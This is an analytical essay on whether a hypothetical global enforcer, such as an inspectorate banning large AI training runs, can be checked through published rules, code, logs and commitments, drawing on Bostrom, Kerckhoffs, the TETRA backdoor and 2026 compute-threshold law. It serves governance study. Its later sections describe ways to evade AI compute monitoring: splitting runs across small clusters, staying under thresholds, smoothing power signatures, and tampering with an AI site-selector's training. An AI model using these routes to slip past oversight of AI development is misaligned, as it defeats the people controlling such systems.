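# Transparency, open code and verifiable commitments as checks on a global enforcer

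## What a global enforcer is and what outsiders could be shown

A global enforcer is a single body, whether human, automated or mixed, that can enforce certain rules everywhere and has no rival able to stop it. No such body exists. The idea comes from writers on catastrophic risk, who fear that some future technology will let a small group or one reckless government kill on an enormous scale, and who doubt that separate states could prevent it. The enforcer's mandate would consist of a short list of things to prevent and the means it may use to prevent them.

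An enforcer that nobody can stop might ignore its mandate. Transparency is one possible safeguard. If the enforcer published its rules, its software or records of its decisions, outsiders (anyone who does not work for it, such as a state, a court, a journalist or a citizen) might catch it in an abuse. But evaders, people who want to do what the mandate forbids, could study the same publications to avoid detection. Whether outsiders would gain more than evaders depends on what the enforcer publishes and what sort of body it is.

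### The proposals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, named the broadest version of a global enforcer a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom also imagined a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions such as security.

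A global enforcer resembles that machine. It needs the power to put down threats to its supremacy, but not the power to set taxes or draw borders. This is troubling because an agency that can put down such threats can also widen its own mandate, regardless of its founding text.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why people might still want a global enforcer. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably intercept every plotter on their territory, no institution can reliably solve the gravest coordination problems between states, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from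 glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that threats of punishment would fail to deter more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

The remedy Bostrom examines combines preventive policing with global governance. Under preventive policing, states watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and relays anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. Software and human overseers watch the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of global output. The plan also needs global governance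 strong enough to impose decisions on any nation, since one country that declined to police its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would leave everyone else exposed.

Bostrom says he is offering one consideration in favour of all this and leaving open whether it would be good on balance. He warns of dangers including a standing apparatus for "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard, in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each decision-maker sees only the information she legitimately needs. He adds that people might subvert even a well-intentioned project while building it, or find its design flaws only after a period of normal operation. Structured transparency governs what people within the arrangement may see and do, but not what everyone else would see. His bomb example shows why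 informing outsiders is awkward. The government in that story cannot explain its ban on physics research without spreading the recipe, and its critics can reply that a government that justifies draconian measures with secret information is dangerously unaccountable.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) asked whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible. He meant surveillance with very strong guarantees, mathematical where mathematics applies, that it suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He observed that most existing surveillance regimes have developed with little external oversight of their design or operation. He found this encouraging because it means that many obvious improvements remain untried, but it may also mean that the people who build such systems have seldom wanted oversight.

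A rather different proposal comes from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with emerging technology. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper of 2017, wanted arms control for advanced nanotechnology, that is, manufacturing with atomic precision. Satellites can spot much of what goes into a nuclear weapons programme. They cannot spot a few people at work in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment, so the monitoring would have to be far more intrusive, and the paper distinguishes three ways of doing it:

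1. Top-down surveillance, in which an authority watches everyone. This tends to lead to abuse.
2. Mutual surveillance, in which the public also watches the authority. The writer David Brin advocated it in *The Transparent Society*. It could hold abuse in check but would destroy privacy.
3. An automatic network that keeps its data confined and reveals nothing to any human unless clear tripwire criteria, agreed in advance, are met. Peterson and colleagues prefer this one and admit that it would be difficult to build.

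The automatic network has a small precedent, though it is better evidence that such a system can be built than that a government would keep it. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a monitoring system called ThinThread that filtered and encrypted what it collected. Analysts could decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to link that person with serious crime. The agency cancelled the programme shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system without those protections.

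For enforcement, Peterson and colleagues borrow the "active shield" from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. It is a network of machines that detects attacks and reacts to them. The machines also watch one another and act physically against any that malfunction. Once complete, the shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force". The paper opposes any unitary ruler, and Peterson and colleagues might well object to seeing their system classed with a world state. But for people subject to the shield, the difference is smaller than it looks. The shield is still a global enforcer because its rules apply everywhere and nobody outside the network can stop it, although it has rivals inside the network.

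They set two conditions for trusting it. Its designers must work in the open, with open-source code, and the parties must commit on the record to deploying it simultaneously, so that nobody has to rely on the honesty of any one institution. The second condition may fail, because a side that finishes early could strike first, and they "see no simple answer" to that. A later book chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, also calls for open-source enforcement logic and gives another reason to worry about who controls the enforcer. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an illegitimate order, which protects everyone else. Machines will not refuse unless somebody designs them to, and it is easiest to deploy them before anyone knows how to do that.

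An open design seems necessary, because outsiders could have little confidence in an all-powerful machine with a secret blueprint. The case that openness is sufficient is much weaker. A proof that a chip design is secure is worth little if the factory has added a trap door, a problem raised in the 2017 paper itself.

### A training-run inspectorate as an example

Governments are far from agreeing to anything of this kind. In September 2026, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body on AI (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). The United States abstained, and President Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the UN General Assembly (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

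*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would prohibit training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, AI chips that together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

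A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, while an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The body would come close to being a global enforcer for almost everyone else, but not for those two governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

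A simplified enforcer, with invented figures, can serve as a test case. Suppose an inspectorate's only job is to enforce a ban on unlicensed large AI training runs. It monitors 5,000 data centres remotely, inspects 200 of them a year, and can shut down any site where it finds a violation. No state or company can resist a shutdown.

### Abuses an outsider would want to detect

Biased targeting is the abuse that is easiest to detect from numbers. If the inspectorate picks its 200 inspections a year at random from 5,000 data centres, a country with 500 of those centres should receive about 20. Sixty would be practically impossible by chance. But the inspectorate may say that it picks sites on suspicion, and that this country has given it more grounds for suspicion. To check that claim, an outsider needs to know what counts as suspicious, and that information would also help evaders.

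The inspectorate might also act beyond its mandate. It could close a data centre because a troublesome newspaper keeps its servers there, or pass a company's trade secrets to a competitor. Outsiders would see the shutdown but might not notice the leak. The Foresight Institute chapter makes the same point about machines that monitor each other, which can detect when one of them uses force but not when it quietly hands over information.

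An enforcer could invent evidence to make an improper closure look proper. For example, an official could alter a site's power readings to show a forbidden training run, leaving the owner to prove that it never took place. Deliberate inaction is harder to catch because no owner has a reason to complain. If sensors detected a favoured laboratory training a banned model, the inspectorate could file the alert and send nobody to investigate.

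Hidden control by a faction is the gravest of these abuses. It may leave no trace for years, because a captured inspectorate might behave properly until the one occasion that matters to the faction. Bostrom warned that if a special interest group or a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. The Foresight chapter adds that greater power attracts fiercer competition for it, and that even honest leaders can be extorted. Where software makes the decisions, a faction could take control without holding office by tampering with the training of the AI model that picks the sites.

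### What the enforcer could publish

An enforcer has five main kinds of thing to disclose:

- Rules: the text of the mandate, the thresholds that trigger action and the procedures for inspections, closures and appeals.
- Source code: the human-readable instructions of the software that processes sensor data, picks sites or issues orders.
- Weights: the numbers learned in training that, with the model's code, determine an AI model's outputs.
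- Decision logs: records of each alert, inspection and closure, with the evidence and the reasons.
- Commitments: short published strings that each fix a hidden record, so that the enforcer can reveal the record later but cannot change it.

Rules, code and weights are evidence of what the enforcer is supposed to do or would do, while logs are its own account of what it did. If the inspectorate publishes a commitment to a secret log, outsiders learn nothing about the inspections at the time, but the commitment stops the inspectorate from rewriting the log after a scandal.

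### Four conditions for a useful disclosure

Suppose the inspectorate publishes a list of the 200 sites it inspected last year, with the findings. The list can expose an abuse only if it is true and complete, someone understands it, and someone can act on it.

Outsiders have difficulty checking whether a record is true because they usually don't see the event itself. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. Software can apply an agreed rule correctly to a sensor reading and still reach the wrong result because the reading was false. If an enforcer closes a site because of forged readings, an accurate log of those readings doesn't help the site's owner.

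Completeness is difficult in another way, since a list can be accurate in every line and still omit inspections that would embarrass the inspectorate. Confidentiality makes this worse. The Foresight Institute chapter describes a "double non-transparency" in any monitoring system that protects privacy. Such a system must withhold most of what it observes, which makes it hard to prove that it isn't secretly sharing information improperly.

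Understanding what is disclosed takes money and skill, which are unevenly spread. The same chapter raises this objection to Brin's transparent society, arguing that even if everyone could in theory see everything, some would be far better placed to analyse it. A government with a technical agency might be able to make sense of the inspectorate's code, but a small company whose only data centre has just closed probably could not.

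A global enforcer differs most from an ordinary public body in outsiders' ability to act against it. When a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. Bostrom pointed out that none of these correctives would operate in a bad singleton. The timing of disclosure also matters. The Foresight chapter proposes putting a recorder in every machine able to kill and making the footage public after a delay of perhaps twenty years. It argues that late disclosure is better than none and that negotiators could shorten the delay later. Twenty years may be too long if the enforcer can entrench itself in the meantime.

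By definition, no rival can stop a global enforcer, but it may still need money from member states, chips from manufacturers and inspectors willing to work. People who can withhold these things can act on what they learn about the enforcer, as long as it depends on them.

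## Should an enforcer's methods be secret? Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

An enforcer asked to publish its methods can object that evaders will read them too. Cipher designers have heard this objection for well over a century, and most have learned to distrust it. Their reasons apply much better to some of an enforcer's secrets than to others.

### Kerckhoffs's rule

In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. The key is a small piece of secret information, such as a number or a phrase, that determines how the cipher scrambles a message. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the first requirement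 more briefly by saying that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. Critics call the opposite policy, relying on the enemy's ignorance of the design, "security through obscurity".

The reason for the rule is that a stolen key is easier to replace than a stolen design. Suppose an army has 10,000 cipher machines and a spy copies today's key. The army loses today's messages and issues a new key tomorrow. If its security depends on keeping the design secret and the spy copies the design, it must rebuild all 10,000 machines. Until it does, the enemy can read everything, perhaps including messages it recorded years ago. The army may also never learn of the theft. Changing keys routinely limits the damage in that case, but an army can't replace its machines that often.

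Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't oblige anyone to publish a design. It requires that the system remain secure if the design gets out.

### TETRA

Police forces in much of the world talk over TETRA, a radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued in 1995. Armies, prisons, railways and power grids also use it. ETSI published most of the standard but kept its four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, secret, and showed them only to manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement. European emergency services used TEA2 and their counterparts elsewhere used TEA3. TEA1 was for commercial customers, although some police forces and armies outside Europe also relied on it.

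Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, described how they extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. The radio held its cipher in an encrypted module that only a protected area of one processor could decrypt. The researchers found a flaw in the radio's command interface that let them run their own programs, and used this to gain enough access to send data to the protected area. They had it decrypt data repeatedly and timed how long it took. By clearing chosen parts of a lookup table from the processor's fast memory, they made decryption slightly slower whenever it needed those parts. They used the delays to work out the module's key piece by piece.

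The worst surprise was in TEA1. Its key is 80 bits long, but one step in the cipher reduces it to 32 effective bits, and according to Midnight Blue, the researchers' company, that step has no other purpose. A 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values. The journalist Kim Zetter (2023) reported in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the researchers could find the key in less than a minute on a standard laptop. At 4.3 billion guesses a minute, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 500 million years.

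The researchers found four other flaws. One let an attacker with a false base station decrypt messages whichever cipher the radio used. Another let anyone with modest equipment track individual radios. Midnight Blue pointed out that this could warn criminals that special forces were on their way. Someone evading an enforcer would want the same warning, and a quarter of a century of secrecy had not protected the radios from such tracking.

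Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI group responsible for the standard, defended it in his interview with Zetter. He said that export rules had forced the weakness on the designers, that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, and that customers who needed high security should add another layer of encryption. He also said he knew of no attacks. Midnight Blue answered the claim that 32 bits had once been enough by running the attack on a laptop from 1998. Someone who only intercepts and decrypts TEA1 traffic leaves nothing to detect, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none took place.

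Murgatroyd's best argument was that all the flaws except the one in TEA1 lay in the part of the standard that ETSI had published. Meijer and colleagues agree that one of the most severe flaws could have been found without the ciphers, but they suspect that secrecy about the ciphers had discouraged researchers from studying TETRA at all. Both readings fit the facts, so the case is only weak evidence that publishing the ciphers would have exposed the accidental flaws. It is strong evidence, though, that secrecy can hide a deliberate weakness for decades.

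By then ETSI had written three replacement ciphers, which it also planned to keep secret. Murgatroyd said this was on the "strong recommendation" of governments. He accepted that ETSI could publish them if it chose, but when Zetter asked why it didn't, he said he did not know. In November 2023 ETSI changed its mind and announced that it would release all the TETRA ciphers. Murgatroyd had recommended a further layer of encryption, but in 2025 the same researchers reported that one scheme for this cut a 128-bit key to 56 effective bits.

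### What would an enforcer's key be?

The inspectorate that polices training runs picks which data centres to inspect by random draw, and that draw is its nearest equivalent to a key. If the list of chosen sites leaks, the inspectorate can draw another overnight with almost no effort.

Sensor positions are harder to replace. If an engineer sells the standard layout, the inspectorate must send people to thousands of buildings, and some sensors can't be moved because, for example, a power meter has to sit on the power supply. The sensors also spend years inside buildings owned by the people under suspicion. Meijer and colleagues argue that keeping a design confidential while distributing it in millions of devices eventually fails. Five thousand sites are far fewer than millions of radios, but one patient owner searching a single building would be enough to expose the standard layout. The inspectorate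 should assume that evaders know where its sensors are.

A leaked key can be replaced, but an exposed informant may go to prison or die, and others who are thinking of coming forward will hear about it. Kerckhoffs's principle gives no reason to publish informants' names, though it does give a reason to worry about an enforcer that could not detect violations without informants.

Some detection methods are also impossible to replace. Suppose the inspectorate recognises a forbidden training run by a pattern in the site's electricity use. Once evaders know the pattern, they can install batteries to smooth it out, and the inspectorate may have no other pattern to look for. The analogy with ciphers is weakest here, because a cryptographer can discard any design that would not survive publication and choose a better one, but an enforcer must work with whatever traces the forbidden activity leaves.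 The recipe in Bostrom's story of the homemade nuclear bomb is a more extreme example, since nobody can cancel it and issue a new one.

Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports publishing how the inspectorate randomly selects sites, while keeping the selected sites secret until the inspectors arrive. For a detection method that would fail if people knew how it worked, the principle implies little more than that the inspectorate should find a sturdier one.

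### The case for secrecy

The law professor Peter Swire began *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) with two slogans that cannot both be right everywhere. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. To decide between them, Swire asked how much a disclosure tells attackers that they would not have found out anyway, and how much it helps defenders repair the system or warn one another. The answers give four cases, and the last column here applies each to the inspectorate.

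| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The design of a commercially available seal that outside laboratories could test and improve |
| Military | High | Low | The positions of hidden sensors |
| Information sharing | High | High | A new flaw in a meter that thousands of site operators must repair |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The address of the inspectorate's headquarters |

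On this account, secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden pit stops the first soldiers who charge across the field but few of those who come after. Attackers of firewalls, mass-market software and encryption can try again and again at little risk and learn from each attempt, so hiding the design helps the defender little. Military secrets last longer because attackers make fewer attempts and risk more in each. Soldiers also know who is on their own side and have a chain of command to put repairs in place, so they can tell each other about flaws without telling the public.

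A global enforcer looks much more like an army than a software company. It knows its own staff and can order every site to replace a sensor. Probing it is also risky, since an evader who tests it with a forbidden training run may lose a data centre. Swire himself, in a comment on the security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, called surveillance the one clear area where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret.

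Evidence from software also supports this side. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. The comparison favours careful disclosure over immediate disclosure, but it doesn't show that permanent silence would have been better still. The TETRA researchers, who believe in openness, were also careful. They waited more than a year and a half after first contacting the Dutch authorities before publishing, and they never released working attack code.

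The security practitioner Dave Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's comparison of computers with physical defences. He asked whether people would know if someone had hacked them that day, as they would if someone had stolen their chair. Similarly, if a forbidden run goes unnoticed, the evader learns that its method works, while the inspectorate learns nothing. A government with hundreds of data centres could begin with a run slightly over the limit, blame an accounting error if inspectors arrived, and go a little further each time they did not. The inspectorate could therefore keep relying on a secret detection method long after evaders had discovered it.

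The security engineer Ross Anderson reached a more neutral result in a 2002 paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. Suppose a system contains many flaws and that an hour of testing finds flaw *i* at a rate *E<sub>i</sub>*. After *t* hours of testing and repair, that flaw has a probability of *e<sup>−E<sub>i</sub>t</sup>* of remaining. The rate at which an attacker then finds flaws is

Σ *E<sub>i</sub> e<sup>−E<sub>i</sub>t</sup>* ≈ *K/t*,

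where *K* is roughly constant for a large system whose flaws range from obvious to obscure. Now suppose that secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find, for testers and attackers alike. Each *E<sub>i</sub>* becomes *E<sub>i</sub>*/λ, and the rate becomes

(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K/t*,

the same as before. With λ equal to ten, each flaw is ten times harder for an attacker to find, but the testers have left so many more of them that the attacker does equally well. Open and closed systems are then equally secure, and the interesting question is what breaks the tie.

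An enforcer could make secrecy the safer choice by giving its own testers full access. If they put in as many hours as the public would have, the attacker's rate falls to *K*/(λ*t*), which is lower than openness can achieve. But an enforcer may well not hire that many testers, particularly if nobody can see whether it has. Secrecy may also hinder honest researchers more than evaders. Meijer and colleagues make this complaint about TETRA, where the non-disclosure agreement bound law-abiding scientists but did nothing to stop a spy from stealing the specification.

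Anderson's calculation also assumes that flaws are accidents that testers will repair when they find them. The weakness in TEA1 was deliberate, and the people who knew of it left it there, so more internal testing would not have helped. Nor would it help against an abuse that the enforcer's leaders had ordered. Even if secrecy keeps evaders out, it does not follow that outsiders can do without disclosure.

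### Secrecy that protects the enforcer from criticism

Swire separated these questions in a later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which covers government agencies as well as companies. An organisation may keep a secret because disclosure would help attackers or because it would put the organisation at a disadvantage, and these two reasons are largely independent. An enforcer has no competitors, but it has a reputation, and it will be tempted to claim that disclosing anything embarrassing would help evaders.

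TETRA is an example. Zetter suggested to Murgatroyd that ETSI could have kept the TEA1 cipher private and still told customers the key's actual strength. He replied that customers were responsible for ensuring their systems were secure enough, but conceded that this was difficult with a private algorithm. Disclosing the strength would have encouraged attackers somewhat, but it would also have let a railway or an electricity company decide whether to buy something else. Governments capable of exploiting the weakness probably already knew about it, but the customers did not.

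The inspectorate should keep informants' names secret from evaders. It can publish the number of closures that rested on an informant's word alone and were later overturned on appeal, because critics would learn a great deal from that number and evaders very little. Other figures are harder to decide on. If tests show that the inspectorate misses four in ten forbidden runs, the public has a strong claim to know that it is paying for a poor system, but publishing the figure would encourage evaders. A reasonable compromise might be to publish it after the inspectorate has had a fixed time to improve, with someone else setting the date.

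Zetter proposed something similar for TETRA, in which independent researchers would examine the secret ciphers and publish their findings once ETSI had fixed the problems. Murgatroyd had no objection as long as the reviewers did not reveal the ciphers themselves. If an enforcer refused even this, its claim to be worried only about evaders would be hard to believe.

Openness can also clear an honest enforcer. The researchers noticed an odd component in TEA3, and one cryptographer told Zetter that it strongly suggested a deliberate backdoor. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers, who said it was harmless, but they were not neutral. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, then examined it with his team and thought it poorly made but could see no way to exploit it. His opinion was worth more than the official one because he had no stake in the answer and other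 cryptographers could check his conclusion.

### The dispute over cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

A current dispute shows how hard it is to tell the two motives apart. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which described two attacks its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use. Outsiders could check both results, but the HAWK attack was easier to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explained that anyone can run the code for a complete attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up like the one on AES may need a formal proof, and experts must still check that it proves the right statement.

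Later findings did concern cryptography in use, and the companies withheld them. On 28 November the consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gave a reason to doubt the rumour that AI companies were withholding dangerous results. Four days later the NSA, the American agency for eavesdropping and code-breaking, and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Cook's guess was reasonable but wrong, which is a warning about how little an outsider can conclude from the companies' silence.

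The announcement gave defenders a reason to act without revealing the method to attackers, but it also caused confusion. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised adopting newer algorithms quickly. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

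*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering requiring that it see significant code-breaking results first and that people in the AI industry hold security clearances for sensitive work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause but found it unclear whether every company had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

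OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause. They said that they had found the weaknesses separately, reported them promptly to the government, and restricted access to them. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they cannot be replaced as a key can, but people can replace the cryptography that depends on that mathematics. Both companies expect to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. Keeping the methods secret protects systems until their cryptography is replaced, and in principle the secrecy can end then. This is a weaker reason for hiding the dates, which would help outsiders judge how promptly the companies and the government had acted.

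The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepted this limited kind of secrecy. She welcomed coordination with security agencies and thought responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time. She objected to slowing discovery itself, because people come to trust ciphers that survive attack and because no one can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction doesn't depend on that financial interest. Delaying publication keeps a known weakness from attackers for a while, but if research stops, defenders don't learn of the next weakness, and someone else may find it.

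Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the report's sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause, when by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

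The NSA both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, and either job gives it good reason to want the first look at a new weakness. The same request would serve both purposes, and an outsider can't tell from the published statements which came first. VandeHei added that the government had rejected or pulled back several AI models in what resembled "a secret regulatory regime", and that it was unclear why the government kept this quiet. He still considered the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

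Soghoian's objection would be much weaker against a global enforcer. He argues that the United States cannot stop foreigners from doing mathematics. An enforcer whose mandate covered such research could try to stop it everywhere. Suppression would then be more likely to work, and fewer people would be able to discover that it had been a mistake or a pretext. The TETRA researchers could buy a radio, take it apart and publish what they found, with a grant from a Dutch foundation and help from the Dutch national cybersecurity centre. An enforcer that could forbid such work would be much less likely to be caught keeping a bad secret.

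## Publishing exact thresholds and keeping inspections unpredictable

The inspectorate's mandate forbids large unlicensed training runs, so someone has to decide what counts as large. If the mandate sets an exact, published threshold, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a data centre's owner can tell whether a run needs a licence, and an outsider can tell that a closure over a smaller run was improper. But evaders also learn exactly how much they can do without a licence. Whether they stay under the threshold or risk crossing it depends partly on how often inspectors come, so the inspectorate also has to decide how much to publish about the frequency of inspections.

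### Crowding under the line

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people avoid a report by making several smaller deposits of, say, $9,000. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in 1986, even when the money is legally earned. The law caught many people it should not have. A shop may have an innocent reason for small deposits, such as an insurance policy that covers cash only up to $10,000. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration sampled structuring investigations and found that about nine in ten involved legally earned money. An enforcer that treats activity close to its threshold as suspicious will also catch innocent people.

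Car makers keep many models just on the lower-tax side of fuel-economy thresholds. The United States charges a "gas guzzler" tax on each new car that gets less than 22.5 miles per gallon, and the tax rises in steps as mileage falls below 21.5, 20.5 and so on. A tenth of a mile per gallon can therefore change the tax on every car of a model by hundreds of dollars. Far more models have ratings that end in .5 or just above it than in .4. Without the tax, each digit after the decimal point should be equally common, and chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 10,000.

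Chip designers have done something similar with export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Within weeks the company was offering China the A800, with the same processing power but links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government dropped the link-speed test and tightened the limits on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but very fast memory, so it is good at running already-trained models.

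The car that gains a tenth of a mile per gallon burns slightly less fuel. Slowing the links between chips withheld much less than the government wanted. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed in the same way.

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name "strategic classification". When a designer publishes a rule that sorts people by some measurable feature, people change the feature if doing so costs less than the rule would cost them. Suppose an inspectorate wants to license runs planned above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A licence costs a developer $5 million in fees and delay, and each 10<sup>23</sup> operations trimmed from a run without losing capability costs $1 million. If the line is at 10<sup>24</sup>, developers planning runs between 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> will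 trim them to fit. The inspectorate can anticipate this and set the line at 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so that developers planning runs above 10<sup>24</sup> find it cheaper to apply for a licence. But developers planning harmless runs between the two numbers must then pay for trimming too, and the correction works only if the inspectorate knows roughly what trimming costs.

### Compute thresholds in current law

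AI laws already use exact thresholds. They attach duties such as reporting and safety planning to large training runs, but none bans a run for its size.

| Law | Line | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
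| New York RAISE Act | The same two lines as California | Final version signed in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revoked |

New York's original bill used computing costs to decide which developers counted as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that California's revenue test replaced that measure. New York opened a registration portal for developers in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and a law in Illinois takes effect in 2027. A draft federal bill described in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) would override state laws on AI development.

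Nobody can yet say with confidence how often developers keep their training compute just below these thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. If many models are reported just below 10<sup>25</sup>, developers might have deliberately limited the training runs to stay under the threshold, or they might have chosen estimates that fell below it.

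Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, relays four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model already trained, or use more compute when the model answers questions, which requires no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length.

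Exemptions create further thresholds. Under the guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the modifying company could use almost 10<sup>25</sup> more, nearly enough to reach the EU's main threshold by itself, and stay exempt. California's law closes part of this gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), it counts compute used for fine-tuning and other modifications towards the total.

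A global ban would depend on its threshold much more than these laws do. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models trained below the threshold stay harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition, because a developer could split one run among many small clusters that each comply with the rules, much as a depositor can split a deposit. The paper suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted size, but a lower size limit would force the enforcer to watch more people.

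The right threshold is also disputed, and it will change over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four would prohibit training above a specified size, with limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousandfold difference. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise as developers use more compute. At the historical pace of doubling every six months, frontier training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. If the aim is instead to keep dangerous models from existing, the threshold may have to fall, because better methods extract more capability from the same compute. Publishing the threshold at least lets outsiders see whether the enforcer raises or lowers it, and whose projects exceed it.

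### When a violation stops paying

Some evaders will ignore the line and hope that no inspector comes. Let *g* be what the violation is worth to the evader and *F* the penalty. Let *p* be the probability of an inspection, and *d* the probability that an inspector who visits finds the violation. The evader keeps *g* with probability 1 − *pd*. With probability *pd* she loses the gain and pays *F*. The violation stops paying when

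(1 − *pd*)*g* − *pdF* < 0, that is, when *pd* > *g*/(*g* + *F*).

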